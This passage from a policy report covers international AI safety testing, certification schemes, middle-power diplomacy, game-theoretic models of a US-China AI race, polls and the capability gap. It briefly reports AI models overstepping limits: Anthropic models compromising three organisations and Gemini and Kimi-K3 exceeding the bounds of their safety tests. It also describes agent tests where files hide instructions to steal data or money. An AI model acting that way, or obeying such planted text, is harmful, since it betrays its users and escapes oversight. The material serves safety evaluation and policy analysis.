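| July 2025, Vancouver | Agents: fraud, data leaks and hacking | Singapore (fraud and leaks), UK (hacking) | No |

The United States helped lead the pilot under President Biden, but the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) does not list it among the participants in the language test. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) names no American participant in the agent test either, although the hacking part of that test used software from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

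In their tests on fraud and data leaks, the institutes used a large model whose developer keeps its weights secret (Model A) and a smaller one with public weights (Model B). They gave each model 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Some tasks were plainly harmful requests, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless requests, but a file the agent had to read contained hidden instructions to steal data or money. The rest could easily lead to an accident, for example a request to write to someone who shares a name with several other people.

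Singapore ran the main tests with simulated tools, so no agent could do real damage. Institutes then marked the results in languages they knew, and two other AI models served as automatic judges. France also tried a different model and prompt for the judges, while South Korea varied the models' settings and size.

On average, Model A passed 46% of the tasks and Model B 23%. In the earlier test of ordinary conversations, the best pass rates had reached about 99%. The agents' low pass rates reflect both safety and skill, because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless request or using its tools badly. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks.

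In the hacking part, the UK, the EU and Australia gave two open models 119 exercises from two published collections, with ten attempts at each. They then changed one setting at a time. The choice of collection affected the success rate more than anything else. Rewording the prompt or removing a tool made no significant difference. Raising the "temperature", which makes a model's output more random, worsened one model's performance but not the other's.

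### Why two institutes can get different results

In the fraud and leak tests, different people marked different languages, and they sometimes disagreed about what counts as harm, such as whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymizing it. Some markers gave nearly every result a pass or a fail, while others more often chose "not applicable". A "not applicable" lowered the pass rate as much as a fail did, because the rate is the number of passes divided by the number of all tasks.

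Model A's pass rate ranged from about 33% to 57% depending on the language. Some of that spread may come from the markers or from mistakes in translating the tools. Each model attempted the tasks only once in each language, and a difference of two percentage points is about three tasks. Automatic judges don't solve the problem, because even the better one disagreed with the human markers on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language. The judges were usually too lenient, but in Mandarin both were stricter than the humans.

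The hacking results depend heavily on how testers count repeated attempts. One model solved 45 of the 79 exercises in one collection on some attempts but not on others. Suppose a model succeeds in 20% of its attempts at a break-in. An institute that reports the average success rate will publish 20%, while one that reports the chance of at least one success in ten attempts will publish about 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Both figures are correct, but the higher one sounds more alarming. It is also usually more relevant to security, since an attacker can try again.

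These differences arose among friendly governments that shared their tasks and marking guides. Rivals testing separately could reach opposite verdicts on the same model even in good faith, which is a problem for any treaty that lets institutes decide which models are safe enough. The network's first guidance document, completed in 2026, sets out how testers can make their settings and scoring comparable. Canada's institute also wants testers to publish their methods, except for sensitive details of tests in areas such as biological weapons and hacking. That exception is sensible, but it means outsiders will find it hardest to compare results for the most dangerous abilities.

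### Certifying states instead of companies

Testing together obliges nobody to act on the results. Trager and colleagues propose a group with more force, built around an International AI Organization (IAIO). It would work in three steps:

1. The IAIO sets minimum standards with national regulators and companies. For example, states might have to license any model that takes more than 10²⁴ operations to train, and any data centre with more than 1,000 advanced chips.
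2. It checks whether each state has suitable laws and can enforce them. It certifies the state, not its companies.
3. Members ban imports of products that rely on AI from uncertified states. They can also refuse to sell those states chips.

Aviation already works similarly. A UN agency audits how well each state supervises its airlines. If the US aviation regulator finds that a country falls short of the UN agency's standards, it can bar that country's airlines from the United States.

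Under this plan, national regulators inspect their own companies, so a state doesn't have to let foreign inspectors see its best models. A country without enough experts could ask the IAIO to inspect companies on its behalf. Mistrust remains, because members have to believe the IAIO can spot a regulator that protects its country's leading company.

Trager and colleagues also suggest certifying only states that write the trade restrictions into their own laws. Otherwise each member would be tempted to keep trading with outsiders and leave the others to bear the cost of punishing them.

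Suppose a state outside the group earns 100 units a year from AI-related trade, spread evenly across the world, and meeting the standards would cost it 30. Suppose too that members refuse to trade with outsiders.

| Members' share of the state's trade | Cost of staying outside | Cost of joining if it may still trade with outsiders | Cost of joining if it may not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | 30 | 110 |
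| 40% | 40 | 30 | 90 |
| 70% | 70 | 30 | 60 |

If new members may keep trading with outsiders, the state gains by joining once the group accounts for more than 30% of its trade. If they may not, the threshold is 65%. The strict rule therefore makes the group hard to start, though it discourages members from breaking their promises once the group is large. Under the strict rule, departures could also spread. If members accounted for 70% of the state's trade and a market worth 10% left, the group's share would fall to 60%, and a state like this one would do better to leave too. Trager and colleagues warn of such a cascade if a few key markets pull out.

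The example leaves out the safety that a state gains from common rules, and real trade is not spread evenly. The United States has a huge home market, and members that banned American AI would lose the models and chips they depend on. Certification would probably influence a mid-sized exporter far more than either leading power. Customs officers cannot stop a model that anyone can download, and Trager and colleagues concede that software is harder to control than physical goods. They expect trade restrictions of this kind to be compatible with world trade law if members apply them fairly and no less restrictive measure would work.

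### What middle powers can bargain with

Middle powers are states with some economic or diplomatic weight but no leading AI developer. The NUS Asia Research Institute's *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* argues that responsibility for AI safety has passed to "a reluctant coalition" of these states, because Washington and Beijing both put their own interests first. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, advises middle powers to combine their different strengths instead of each trying to become independent in AI.

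Middle powers can't match the leaders' spending, and Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* describes how exposed they are. In June 2026, a US export-control directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most advanced models.

Middle powers' best bargaining tool is the supply of chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Chatham House recommends that other middle powers also make themselves indispensable in one area, such as chip components or energy for data centres. An essay from the research group Forethought argues that middle powers should be willing to side with China, and stop supplying chips to the United States, if Washington denies them the AI they need for their security.

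Carrying out that threat would be risky. ASML's machines contain American parts, so the United States could retaliate, and many middle powers rely on it for their defence. Cutting off new machines also wouldn't affect chips that already exist. Limiting access to markets is a milder option, and it gives some leverage because American companies want European and Japanese customers. Data gives less leverage, because a country can withhold its health records but not the public web pages that developers have already copied.

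So far middle powers have mostly used their influence to build up their own industries. Canada and Germany agreed on a digital alliance that includes work on language models (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany deepen their collaboration on advanced technologies*, 2025). In February 2026 they added a declaration on AI and a Sovereign Technology Alliance, which *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (Government of Canada, 2026) describes as cooperation among "trusted partners". *Cohere’s European push highlights the rise of AI’s middle powers* (Goldman, 2026) reports similar ambitions in countries from France to South Korea. These projects could make their members less dependent, but they are not safety work. RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* argues that the UK and Canada should combine the two aims because people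 will only accept AI they trust.

Safety became a higher priority in the autumn, when leaders and ministers from 21 countries, along with the European Commission, signed the President of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The appeal warned of "serious risks to safety and security". *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it asks for compulsory tests before release, shared incident reports and perhaps a new international body to verify compliance. The United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India did not sign. A month later, Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) urged the UK to help middle powers work together.

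The UK, France and Japan did sign the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) on 9 November, with Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. Nine companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and France's Mistral AI. The companies promised to disclose their models' known risks and to be able to shut models down, even during training. All the signatories agreed to work on a common testing framework, with support from the network of institutes, and to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format.

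The wording gives the companies wide discretion. They will support independent testing "where appropriate", and the signatories will only explore whether a new mechanism for sharing incident reports would help. The declaration contains no deadlines or penalties.

### Whether such groups miss the main danger

The obvious objection is that the most dangerous models come from the United States and China, which these groups cannot control. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* lists incidents from the summer of 2026. Besides the OpenAI attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic's models compromised three organisations in July. Gemini, from Google, and Kimi-K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, went beyond the limits of their safety tests.

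Supporters can reply that a group of countries may get commitments from a company even if the company's own government does not join. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Paris Declaration, although the US government did not. But Google and Moonshot did not sign, and the promises are voluntary. The governments that signed could make the promises binding on companies that sell in their markets. They are unlikely to do so, since Chatham House finds that middle powers' anxiety about losing access to AI has made them less willing to regulate it.

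Small groups may also divide the world into hostile blocs. In November 2026 the United States and its partners signed a declaration under Pax Silica, an American initiative on the supply chains behind AI. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* reports that the declaration creates five working groups but no immediate trade restrictions. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord*, which counts one partner fewer, says the aim is to protect technology from risks involving China. China has its own group, WAICO, which no G7 country has joined, so a government that wants good relations with both powers could come under pressure to choose between them.

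How much a group deepens that division depends on what it keeps from outsiders. A supply-chain pact against China is designed to push the two sides apart. Certification would divide them less if any state that met the standards could qualify, including China, though Beijing might still object to standards it didn't help write. Publishing test methods excludes nobody, and the network could go further by inviting Chinese researchers to mark the Mandarin results in a future exercise, which would not require anyone to share model weights.

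## Does self-interest push a state to race or to hold back?

Small groups of countries cannot limit what the United States and China build, and those two will probably accept limits only if they expect to gain from them. Sceptics and supporters of binding limits disagree about whether the two countries would gain. The answer depends on how likely a catastrophe is, how much worse it would be than losing the race, and whether one state's restraint makes a catastrophe less likely.

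### A worked example

Suppose two states, A and B, each decide once whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 1. Winning is worth 2, and losing or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. A state that races alone wins unless the race ends in catastrophe, which happens with probability q. If both race, the risk of catastrophe is still q, and each has an even chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. The table gives the average payoffs, with A's first.

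| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 1, 1 | 0, 2(1 − q) |
| **A races** | 2(1 − q), 0 | 1 − q, 1 − q |

If B holds back, A gets 1 by doing the same and 2(1 − q) by racing, so holding back is better only if q exceeds one half. If B races, A gets nothing by holding back and 1 − q by racing, so racing is better unless catastrophe is certain. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when q is below one half and an assurance game when q is above it.

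Even when the risk of catastrophe, q, is above one half, a state should hold back only if it thinks its rival's chance of holding back is greater than (1 − q)/q. This threshold falls as the risk rises, from two thirds at 60% to one third at 75%, so a state needs less trust in its rival when the race is more dangerous.

The threshold is as high as one half only because the example treats a catastrophe as no worse than losing. If a catastrophe is worth −8 instead of 0, joint restraint becomes stable once q exceeds 10%. Two governments could therefore agree on the probability of catastrophe and still choose differently. A government that considers domination by its rival as bad as destruction would accept a nearly 50% chance of catastrophe to avoid being dominated.

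### If a catastrophe outweighs victory

Roussel and colleagues use a more detailed model of two states competing to build superintelligence. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its system, while a state that pauses and wins has no such risk. Pausing only slows a state down, and someone eventually wins even if both pause, so the model's "moratorium" is closer to slow, careful development than to a permanent ban.

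A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If W is 1, the loser gets nothing. A loss of control costs both states C, which can be greater than 1. A state with a chance p of winning then expects

p × [s − (1 − s)C] + (1 − p) × [t(1 − W) − (1 − t)C]

Here s is the chance that the state keeps control if it wins, and t is the chance that its rival keeps control if the rival wins. Each is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races.

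Racing raises a state's chance of winning, p, by an amount that depends on σ, the uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. If two equally capable states face little uncertainty (σ = 0.1), a state that races while its rival pauses raises its chance from 50% to 82%. With more uncertainty (σ = 0.2), its chance rises to only 68%.

Roussel and colleagues then calculate how large C must be before a state prefers to pause. P is the state's chance of winning if both make the same choice, and B is 0.15/σ.

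- If the rival pauses: C ≥ (W/0.15) × (1 − e^(−B)) × (1 − P) − 1
- If the rival races: C ≥ (0.85W/0.15) × (e^B − 1) × (1 − P) − 1

For two equally capable states, these formulas give the following thresholds.

| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | C needed to pause if the rival pauses | C needed to pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
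| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

In the first row, both states race if C is below 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in an assurance game, which Roussel and colleagues call "Trust". Above 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does. That never happens in the worked example, where a state that holds back alone always loses. Here it still has an 18% chance of winning, and if it wins, nobody loses control. (When one state is well ahead, there is also a case in which the leader pauses and the follower races.)

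The conclusion depends mainly on C being large compared with W. In the first row, losing safely is worth 0 and winning is worth 1, so a state has reason to join a pause if losing control would be at least 1.6 units worse than losing the race. Anyone who thinks superintelligence could kill everybody will easily accept that. The conclusion also depends on the 15% risk, which Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of researchers. In one survey of more than 2,700, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. If the risk were 5%, the threshold would rise from 1.6 to 2.9.

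Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, citing the Bletchley summit and the creation of AI safety institutes. But most of this official evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, before the United States refused to sign the Paris statement.

### If the rival will deploy anyway

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches almost the opposite conclusion, although a catastrophe hurts both states in this model too. Tan looks at the end of a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform all human cognitive tasks. The payoffs are:

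- for the state that deploys first: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- for the other state: SπV − (1 − π)D

V is the value of the AI, π is the probability that it is safe, and I is the cost of the investment. D is the loss to each state from ruin, and S is the second-place state's share of the benefits. Tan expects S to be close to zero because the winner would dominate the loser completely.

The expected loss from ruin, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a state compares coming first with coming second. Coming first is better once V exceeds I/[(1 − 2S)π], however large D is. But deployment is worthwhile in itself only if V exceeds [I + (1 − π)D]/[(1 − S)π], which rises with D. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", because a state in it deploys even though it expects to end up worse off.

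Suppose the AI is worth 100 to the state that deploys it first and nothing to the other. It requires an investment of 10 and has a 20% chance of causing ruin, in which each state would lose 500. The first state to deploy expects 80 − 100 − 10 = −30, while the other expects −100. If each state would lose 5,000 instead, the figures would be −930 and −1,000, and coming first would still be better by 70.

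Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where neither state is harmed as long as both hold their fire, so the more destructive a war would be, the more it deters both sides. But holding back on AI doesn't protect a state from its rival's mistakes. Fear of disaster can even speed up the race if each state thinks its own system is safer. In the example, a state that thinks its rival's system has only a 70% chance of being safe has an extra incentive of 50 units to deploy first. Tan sees the same reasoning in leaders of AI companies who say they must stay at the frontier because their rivals are less careful.

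The argument is weak because it compares coming first with coming second and leaves out the possibility that nobody deploys. In that case each state would get 0, not counting what it had already invested, which is better than the −30 from deploying first. A state that was confident its rival would wait should therefore wait too. If both deployed at once, with an even chance of being first, each would expect −65, which is better than the −100 from waiting while the rival deploys. With joint waiting included, Tan's payoffs produce an assurance game.

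Tan leaves out joint waiting because the model assumes the race is already under way and the rival will keep accelerating. These assumptions are plausible for the last few weeks of a race, but much less so for a decision made years earlier. Tan also accepts that a state could put safety first if it knew its rival was far from being able to deploy.

The size of the prize causes the problem, so one remedy is to share the benefits. In the example, the second state would have to receive about 48% of them for neither state to have a reason to deploy too early. The other remedy is to make the first state post collateral, which it loses if it deploys without an independent safety certificate. But the collateral would have to be twice each state's loss from ruin, or 1,000 in the example, which is ten times the value of the AI. Tan concedes that nobody could post enough to cover a global catastrophe.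 It is also hard to see who could collect the collateral from the United States or China.

Tan doubts that a smaller disaster would slow the race unless it led governments to adopt such measures. If Tan is right, Anton Leicht's plan to have agreements ready for a crisis would work only if those agreements changed what states gain by winning, rather than just committing them to be careful.

### If nobody wins for good

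In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two developers choose how fast to advance, from a complete pause to full speed, and can change speed at any time. There is no single moment of victory. Fudenberg and Koh have companies in mind but think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, a fraction of the developers' full speed. A disaster is possible only when the more advanced developer is ahead of safety research. It can then happen at any time and would end both developers' profits for good. Until a disaster happens, a developer earns profits at the rate e^(αA − βR), where A is its own capability and R is its rival's. Because α is greater than β, both earn more if they advance together.

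The developers can "pace", which means advancing only as fast as safety research, or race at full speed. In the simplest case, the danger has a constant rate λ whenever they are ahead of safety research. If they discount future profits at a rate r and start level with each other and with safety research, then:

- pacing together forever is worth 1/[r − g(α − β)]
- racing together forever is worth 1/[r − (α − β) + λ]

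Pacing is worth more than racing if λ is greater than (1 − g)(α − β), the growth that both developers give up by slowing down. A developer whose rival always races would also lose ground to that rival by slowing down, so its cutoff is higher, at (1 − g)α.

| Rate of danger | What is stable | Example: α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing, but not permanent joint pacing | Below 0.5 |
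| Between the cutoffs | Either racing or pacing | 0.5 to 1 |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not permanent racing | Above 1 |

The middle row is again an assurance game. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with a danger equivalent to 0.9, in which one developer starts slightly ahead. If it slows down until its rival catches up, and the rival never stops racing, it earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profits, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start. This small difference is enough to make slowing down alone a mistake. The two can still pace together if each threatens to race forever once the other speeds up, but the threat is weaker the longer a speed-up takes to notice.

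Faster safety research makes restraint easier because developers give up less growth. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the cutoffs fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.1 and 0.2. But a pause can come too late, because existing systems remain dangerous until safety research catches up. If they are far enough ahead of it, developers lose more by waiting than they gain, and both race. This is a reason to agree on limits early.

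### Which assumptions decide the result

All three models assume that a disaster would hurt both sides, so that assumption cannot explain why they disagree.

| | Roussel and colleagues | Tan | Fudenberg and Koh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who suffers from a disaster | Both states | Both states | Both developers |
| What the winner gets | An advantage that can be large or small | Almost everything, for good | Higher profits for as long as it leads |
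| Whether one side can reduce the danger by holding back | Yes, because a careful state might win | No, because the rival deploys anyway | Yes, if it is ahead or its rival slows down too |
| Effect of greater danger | More restraint | No more restraint | More restraint |

Shared danger still makes restraint harder than it would otherwise be, because holding back does not protect a state from a catastrophe its rival causes. Suppose that in the worked example a catastrophe struck only the state that caused it and left the other with 1. Holding back while the rival raced would then be worth q, and racing as well would be worth 1 − q/2. If q were above two thirds, the state would do better to hold back.

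How long a victory lasts also matters. If winning were worth 1.5 instead of 2, because the loser could soon catch up, joint restraint would be stable once the risk of catastrophe exceeded one third. So among people who think catastrophe equally likely, those who expect AI to spread quickly should be more hopeful about an agreement than those who expect one country to dominate the world with it.

### How people respond to a rival

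The models assume that states calculate their interests correctly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave, analysing the choices of 338 people paired online as rival companies. In each round, players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. The race lasted nine rounds on average. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, far more than the 0.6 to 2.4 units that each round paid. But the winner could lose everything. The probability of this rose with the share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum set at 10%, 60% or 90%.

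Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. People's general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices either. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the rival's last move best predicted a player's choice. Among players who were level with their rival and had just chosen safely, those whose rival had chosen unsafely had about 1.9 times the odds of choosing unsafely next. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks.

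This is some evidence that people match a rival's restraint as well as recklessness, but the experiment differs from an AI race between states. A setback hurt only the player who took the risk. Two unsafe players also earned more per round than two safe ones, so players had less reason to hold back together. The players were also not officials responsible for a country's security.

Opinion polls show that Americans want both caution and a lead over China. In Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*, a summer 2025 poll of 1,509 adults, 67% favoured pausing the development of AI that outperforms humans at most tasks until regulation is stronger. The question did not mention a rival. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports a Politico poll that did mention one. In that poll, 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy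 humanity, but respondents were split on whether to slow down at the risk of falling behind.

Other polls found more support for caution, even when they mentioned competition. Eight in ten voters preferred developing AI carefully over moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). In April 2026, a majority of 2,702 registered voters surveyed wanted stricter rules even if China might take the lead (Swartz, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). In a Gallup poll, 79% said it was important for the United States to have the most advanced AI, but only 9% wanted to develop AI as quickly as possible at the expense of safety rules.

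None of these polls asked whether people would accept limits if China accepted them too. Someone who supports stricter rules even if China gains would presumably support them if China did not. But "stricter rules" could mean much less than a limit on development, and people may not want a treaty. In a Fox News poll of 1,002 voters in May 2026, 51% wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI and 49% wanted it to act independently. Six in ten Democrats favoured coordination, and six in ten Republicans opposed it. By contrast, *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) found that Americans who valued US dominance in AI still preferred oversight by multinational bodies and public-private partnerships.

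Trust may be a bigger problem than preferences. In a poll by America's New Majority Project, 74% of Americans did not trust China's Communist Party to comply with an agreement to limit AI. In an assurance game, that distrust alone could lead Americans to race.

There is much less evidence from China. The Jamestown Foundation describes a survey of students there in which 80% expected AI to do more good than harm, but that is weak evidence of how they would respond to American restraint. Fear of AI doesn't necessarily make people want restraint. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States. Those who saw more risk in AI were more likely to support its military use, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Perhaps these respondents thought that if AI was dangerous, their own side needed it.

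### What officials would have to believe

The models cannot show which game the United States and China are playing, because their payoffs are assumptions. In the first case from Roussel and colleagues, two equal states race if C is 1 and may both pause if C is 2. Nobody can measure C, and a president facing an election may weigh the costs differently from the country as a whole.

Evidence about leaders' beliefs would narrow the question, especially evidence of how likely they think a loss of control is, how long they expect a winner's advantage to last, and whether they think the other country would race regardless. Public statements are weak evidence of any of these beliefs, because a country that is behind has a reason to exaggerate the danger so that the country ahead slows down, and the country ahead has a reason to play it down.

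Internal risk assessments and intelligence reports would be better evidence, as would decisions in which a government gave something up. If a government stopped one of its own projects for fear of losing control, without asking for anything in return, that would show it valued safety above winning. If it offered to stop once inspectors confirmed that its rival had stopped, its preferences would fit an assurance game. If it refused even with reliable inspection and a willing rival, its preferences would look more like a prisoner's dilemma.

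So far, President Trump's opposition to a slowdown is consistent with a belief that the danger is low. Xi Jinping's calls for human control of AI reveal little about what he believes, because China has not had to give anything up to back them up. If officials in both countries think a catastrophe is unlikely, all three models predict a race.

The predictions differ only if officials become much more worried. Roussel and colleagues, like Fudenberg and Koh, would then expect restraint to become possible, while Tan would expect the race to continue. The incidents of 2026 were a partial test. Afterwards, the two governments agreed on an incident channel but on no limits. This fits Tan's prediction, but it also fits the other models if officials are still not worried enough.

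*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes surveying AI experts in both countries about the risks and how best to address them. It also notes that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said in early 2026 that they would prefer slower development but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. Such a survey should therefore ask separately what experts want and what they expect the other country to do. It could also ask whether they would support a limit if inspectors confirmed that the other side was complying, a question missing from the American polls.

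## Does a capability gap make agreement harder?

The United States is ahead of China in AI, but the size of its lead depends on whether one compares their AI models, their computing power or what the models can do in a cyberattack. Simple theoretical models of a race omit this gap and treat the two states as equals.

### How far ahead the United States is

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open models, whose weights anyone can download, lag behind closed ones, whose developers only sell access. For each open model, Raschka looked for the first day a publicly available closed model scored as well on a combined index of tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on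 4 November, and it grows by one day each day until someone releases a better open model.

The lag between open and closed models is a reasonable guide to the gap between Chinese and American products, because the best open models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American. The gap between the two countries' laboratories may be larger, since American companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. The measured lag also depends on the tests used. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on those with public questions, but 8 to 10 months on those with secret ones. Developers can train on public questions, so public tests may understate the gap.

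Open models are also several months behind in hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measured GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, on an index of cyber tests. An earlier British analysis, described in The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten. The two estimates overlap and use different tests, so they do not show whether the gap has changed since the British analysis.

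Estimates of compute vary depending on what they count. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the computing power from AI chips since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, gives the United States a somewhat larger advantage.

| What the estimate compares | American lead | Date | Source |
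|---|---|---|---|
| Open and closed models, general ability | About 3 months | 3 December 2026 | Raschka |
| Open and closed models, general ability | 4 months on average since January | 29 May 2026 | Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* |
| Open and closed models, hacking | 6–7 months | 16 October 2026 | Barry |
| American and Chinese laboratories | 6–9 months | 12 November 2026 | Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* |
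| AI chips located in each country | About 7 to 1 | 11 November 2026 | Bogaart and colleagues |
| National AI compute | 9 to 1 | 29 October 2026 | Parrack |

The gap is even wider between individual sites and suppliers. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to estimate that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce roughly 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia. But Chinese companies also use Nvidia chips, including some in other countries, so neither comparison covers all the computing power available to them.

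The United States' lead over China looks more secure when measured in compute (seven- or ninefold) than in time (a few months). Parrack thinks compute matters more, because a country with more chips can run more AI researchers and experiments, and later more AI workers throughout its economy and armed forces. On this view, the United States can slow down without losing its lead. One objection is that China might pool its compute while American companies keep theirs separate. If five companies divided a nine-to-one advantage equally, each would have only 1.8 times as much compute as all of China.

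### A freeze or a ceiling

A government that is ahead fears that a limit would let its rival catch up, and the rival fears that the limit would prevent it from doing so. Either fear can be justified, but usually not both about the same limit.

If the United States and China agreed to stop training new models, the United States would keep its better models and several times as many chips to run them on. China would be accepting second place for as long as the agreement lasted. If they instead agreed on a capability ceiling that neither had reached, the United States would get there first and then have to wait while China closed the gap. Either agreement would apply the same rule to both countries, but a freeze would suit the leader and a ceiling the follower. The AI Futures Project's Plan A, with a ceiling that rises over time, would require a bigger concession from Washington than a freeze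 would.

Joint testing raises a smaller version of the same problem. Bucknall and colleagues warned that testers could learn techniques for getting more capability out of a model. Testers also collect the model's answers, which a rival could use to train its own weaker model, a technique called distillation. A few hundred test answers would probably not be enough to copy much. But safety testers often want more access than ordinary customers get, including to a model's reasoning, which is also what a rival would most want.

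### Amodei's plan and China's answer

The leader's dilemma is clearest in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), in which Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access their own employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from their governments. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible". Amodei argued that the United States could keep its lead while slowing down in this way.

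Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei also wanted Washington to keep advanced chips and chip-making machines out of China, and to act against smuggling and the renting of chips abroad. The slowdown and the controls depend on each other. If AI is dangerous enough to need slowing, the United States can safely slow down only if something also slows China, and controls can do that without China's consent.

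Chinese commentators saw the same connection but drew the opposite conclusion. China's commerce ministry treated the essay as evidence that the United States wants "technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, said Amodei was openly trying to widen the American lead while admitting that slowing AI would eventually require China's cooperation. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. This gives Anthropic a commercial reason to want the controls, but the company could still be right about the danger.

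In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) called for coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". Keeping the controls leaves Washington little to bargain with, because easing them is probably the most valuable thing it could offer Beijing in return for verified limits. Amodei could reply that if an agreement failed, the United States couldn't take back the chips it had sold.

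### Controls on chips and on copying

According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Chinese developers have relied on three kinds of American technology: smuggled Nvidia chips, chips rented in data centres outside China, and the outputs of American models. In November 2026 the US government and American laboratories acted against all three. According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, the Commerce Department's rule against renting chips overseas also requires licences for chip exports to five more countries, mostly in Southeast Asia, where the risk of smuggling is high.

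Rhodium Group, a research firm, uses two scenarios to project the ratio of compute installed in the United States to all compute available to Chinese companies. In the first, the United States lets Chinese companies rent chips through American cloud providers. In the second, it strictly enforces its export controls and withdraws the licences that allow Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China.

| US policy | 2027 | 2030, if China's chip industry grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
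|---|---|---|---|
| Rented access through American companies | 7 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

Strict enforcement widens the gap in every column, but by 2030 its size depends heavily on how many chips China can make. Opponents of the controls, such as the former Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang, argue that they push China to become self-reliant sooner. If that is right, the lower right-hand figure is more likely than the one beside it, and the United States would also have lost the influence that comes from supplying China. Rhodium Group expects the administration to follow neither course consistently.

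Distillation is harder to control than chips. A developer can send a stronger model large numbers of questions through many accounts, then train its own model on the answers. Beijing rejects the American accusations of September 2026 against six Chinese companies. Outsiders have trouble judging these accusations because a model can pick up another model's habits from text on the public internet as well as from deliberate copying. Without shared evidence, each new accusation gives each government another reason to distrust the other.

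China has previously tied AI talks to concessions on chips. At the Geneva talks in May 2024, its delegation protested against American restrictions on the Chinese AI industry. By autumn 2026, Beijing seemed more willing to separate the two. It accepted the incident channel although the American proposal left chips out, and Xi Jinping still met President Trump in Shenzhen the week Washington tightened the controls. But Beijing gave up nothing of value in either case, and it may well demand concessions on chips again if asked to limit its models.

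### Who takes risks in an uneven race

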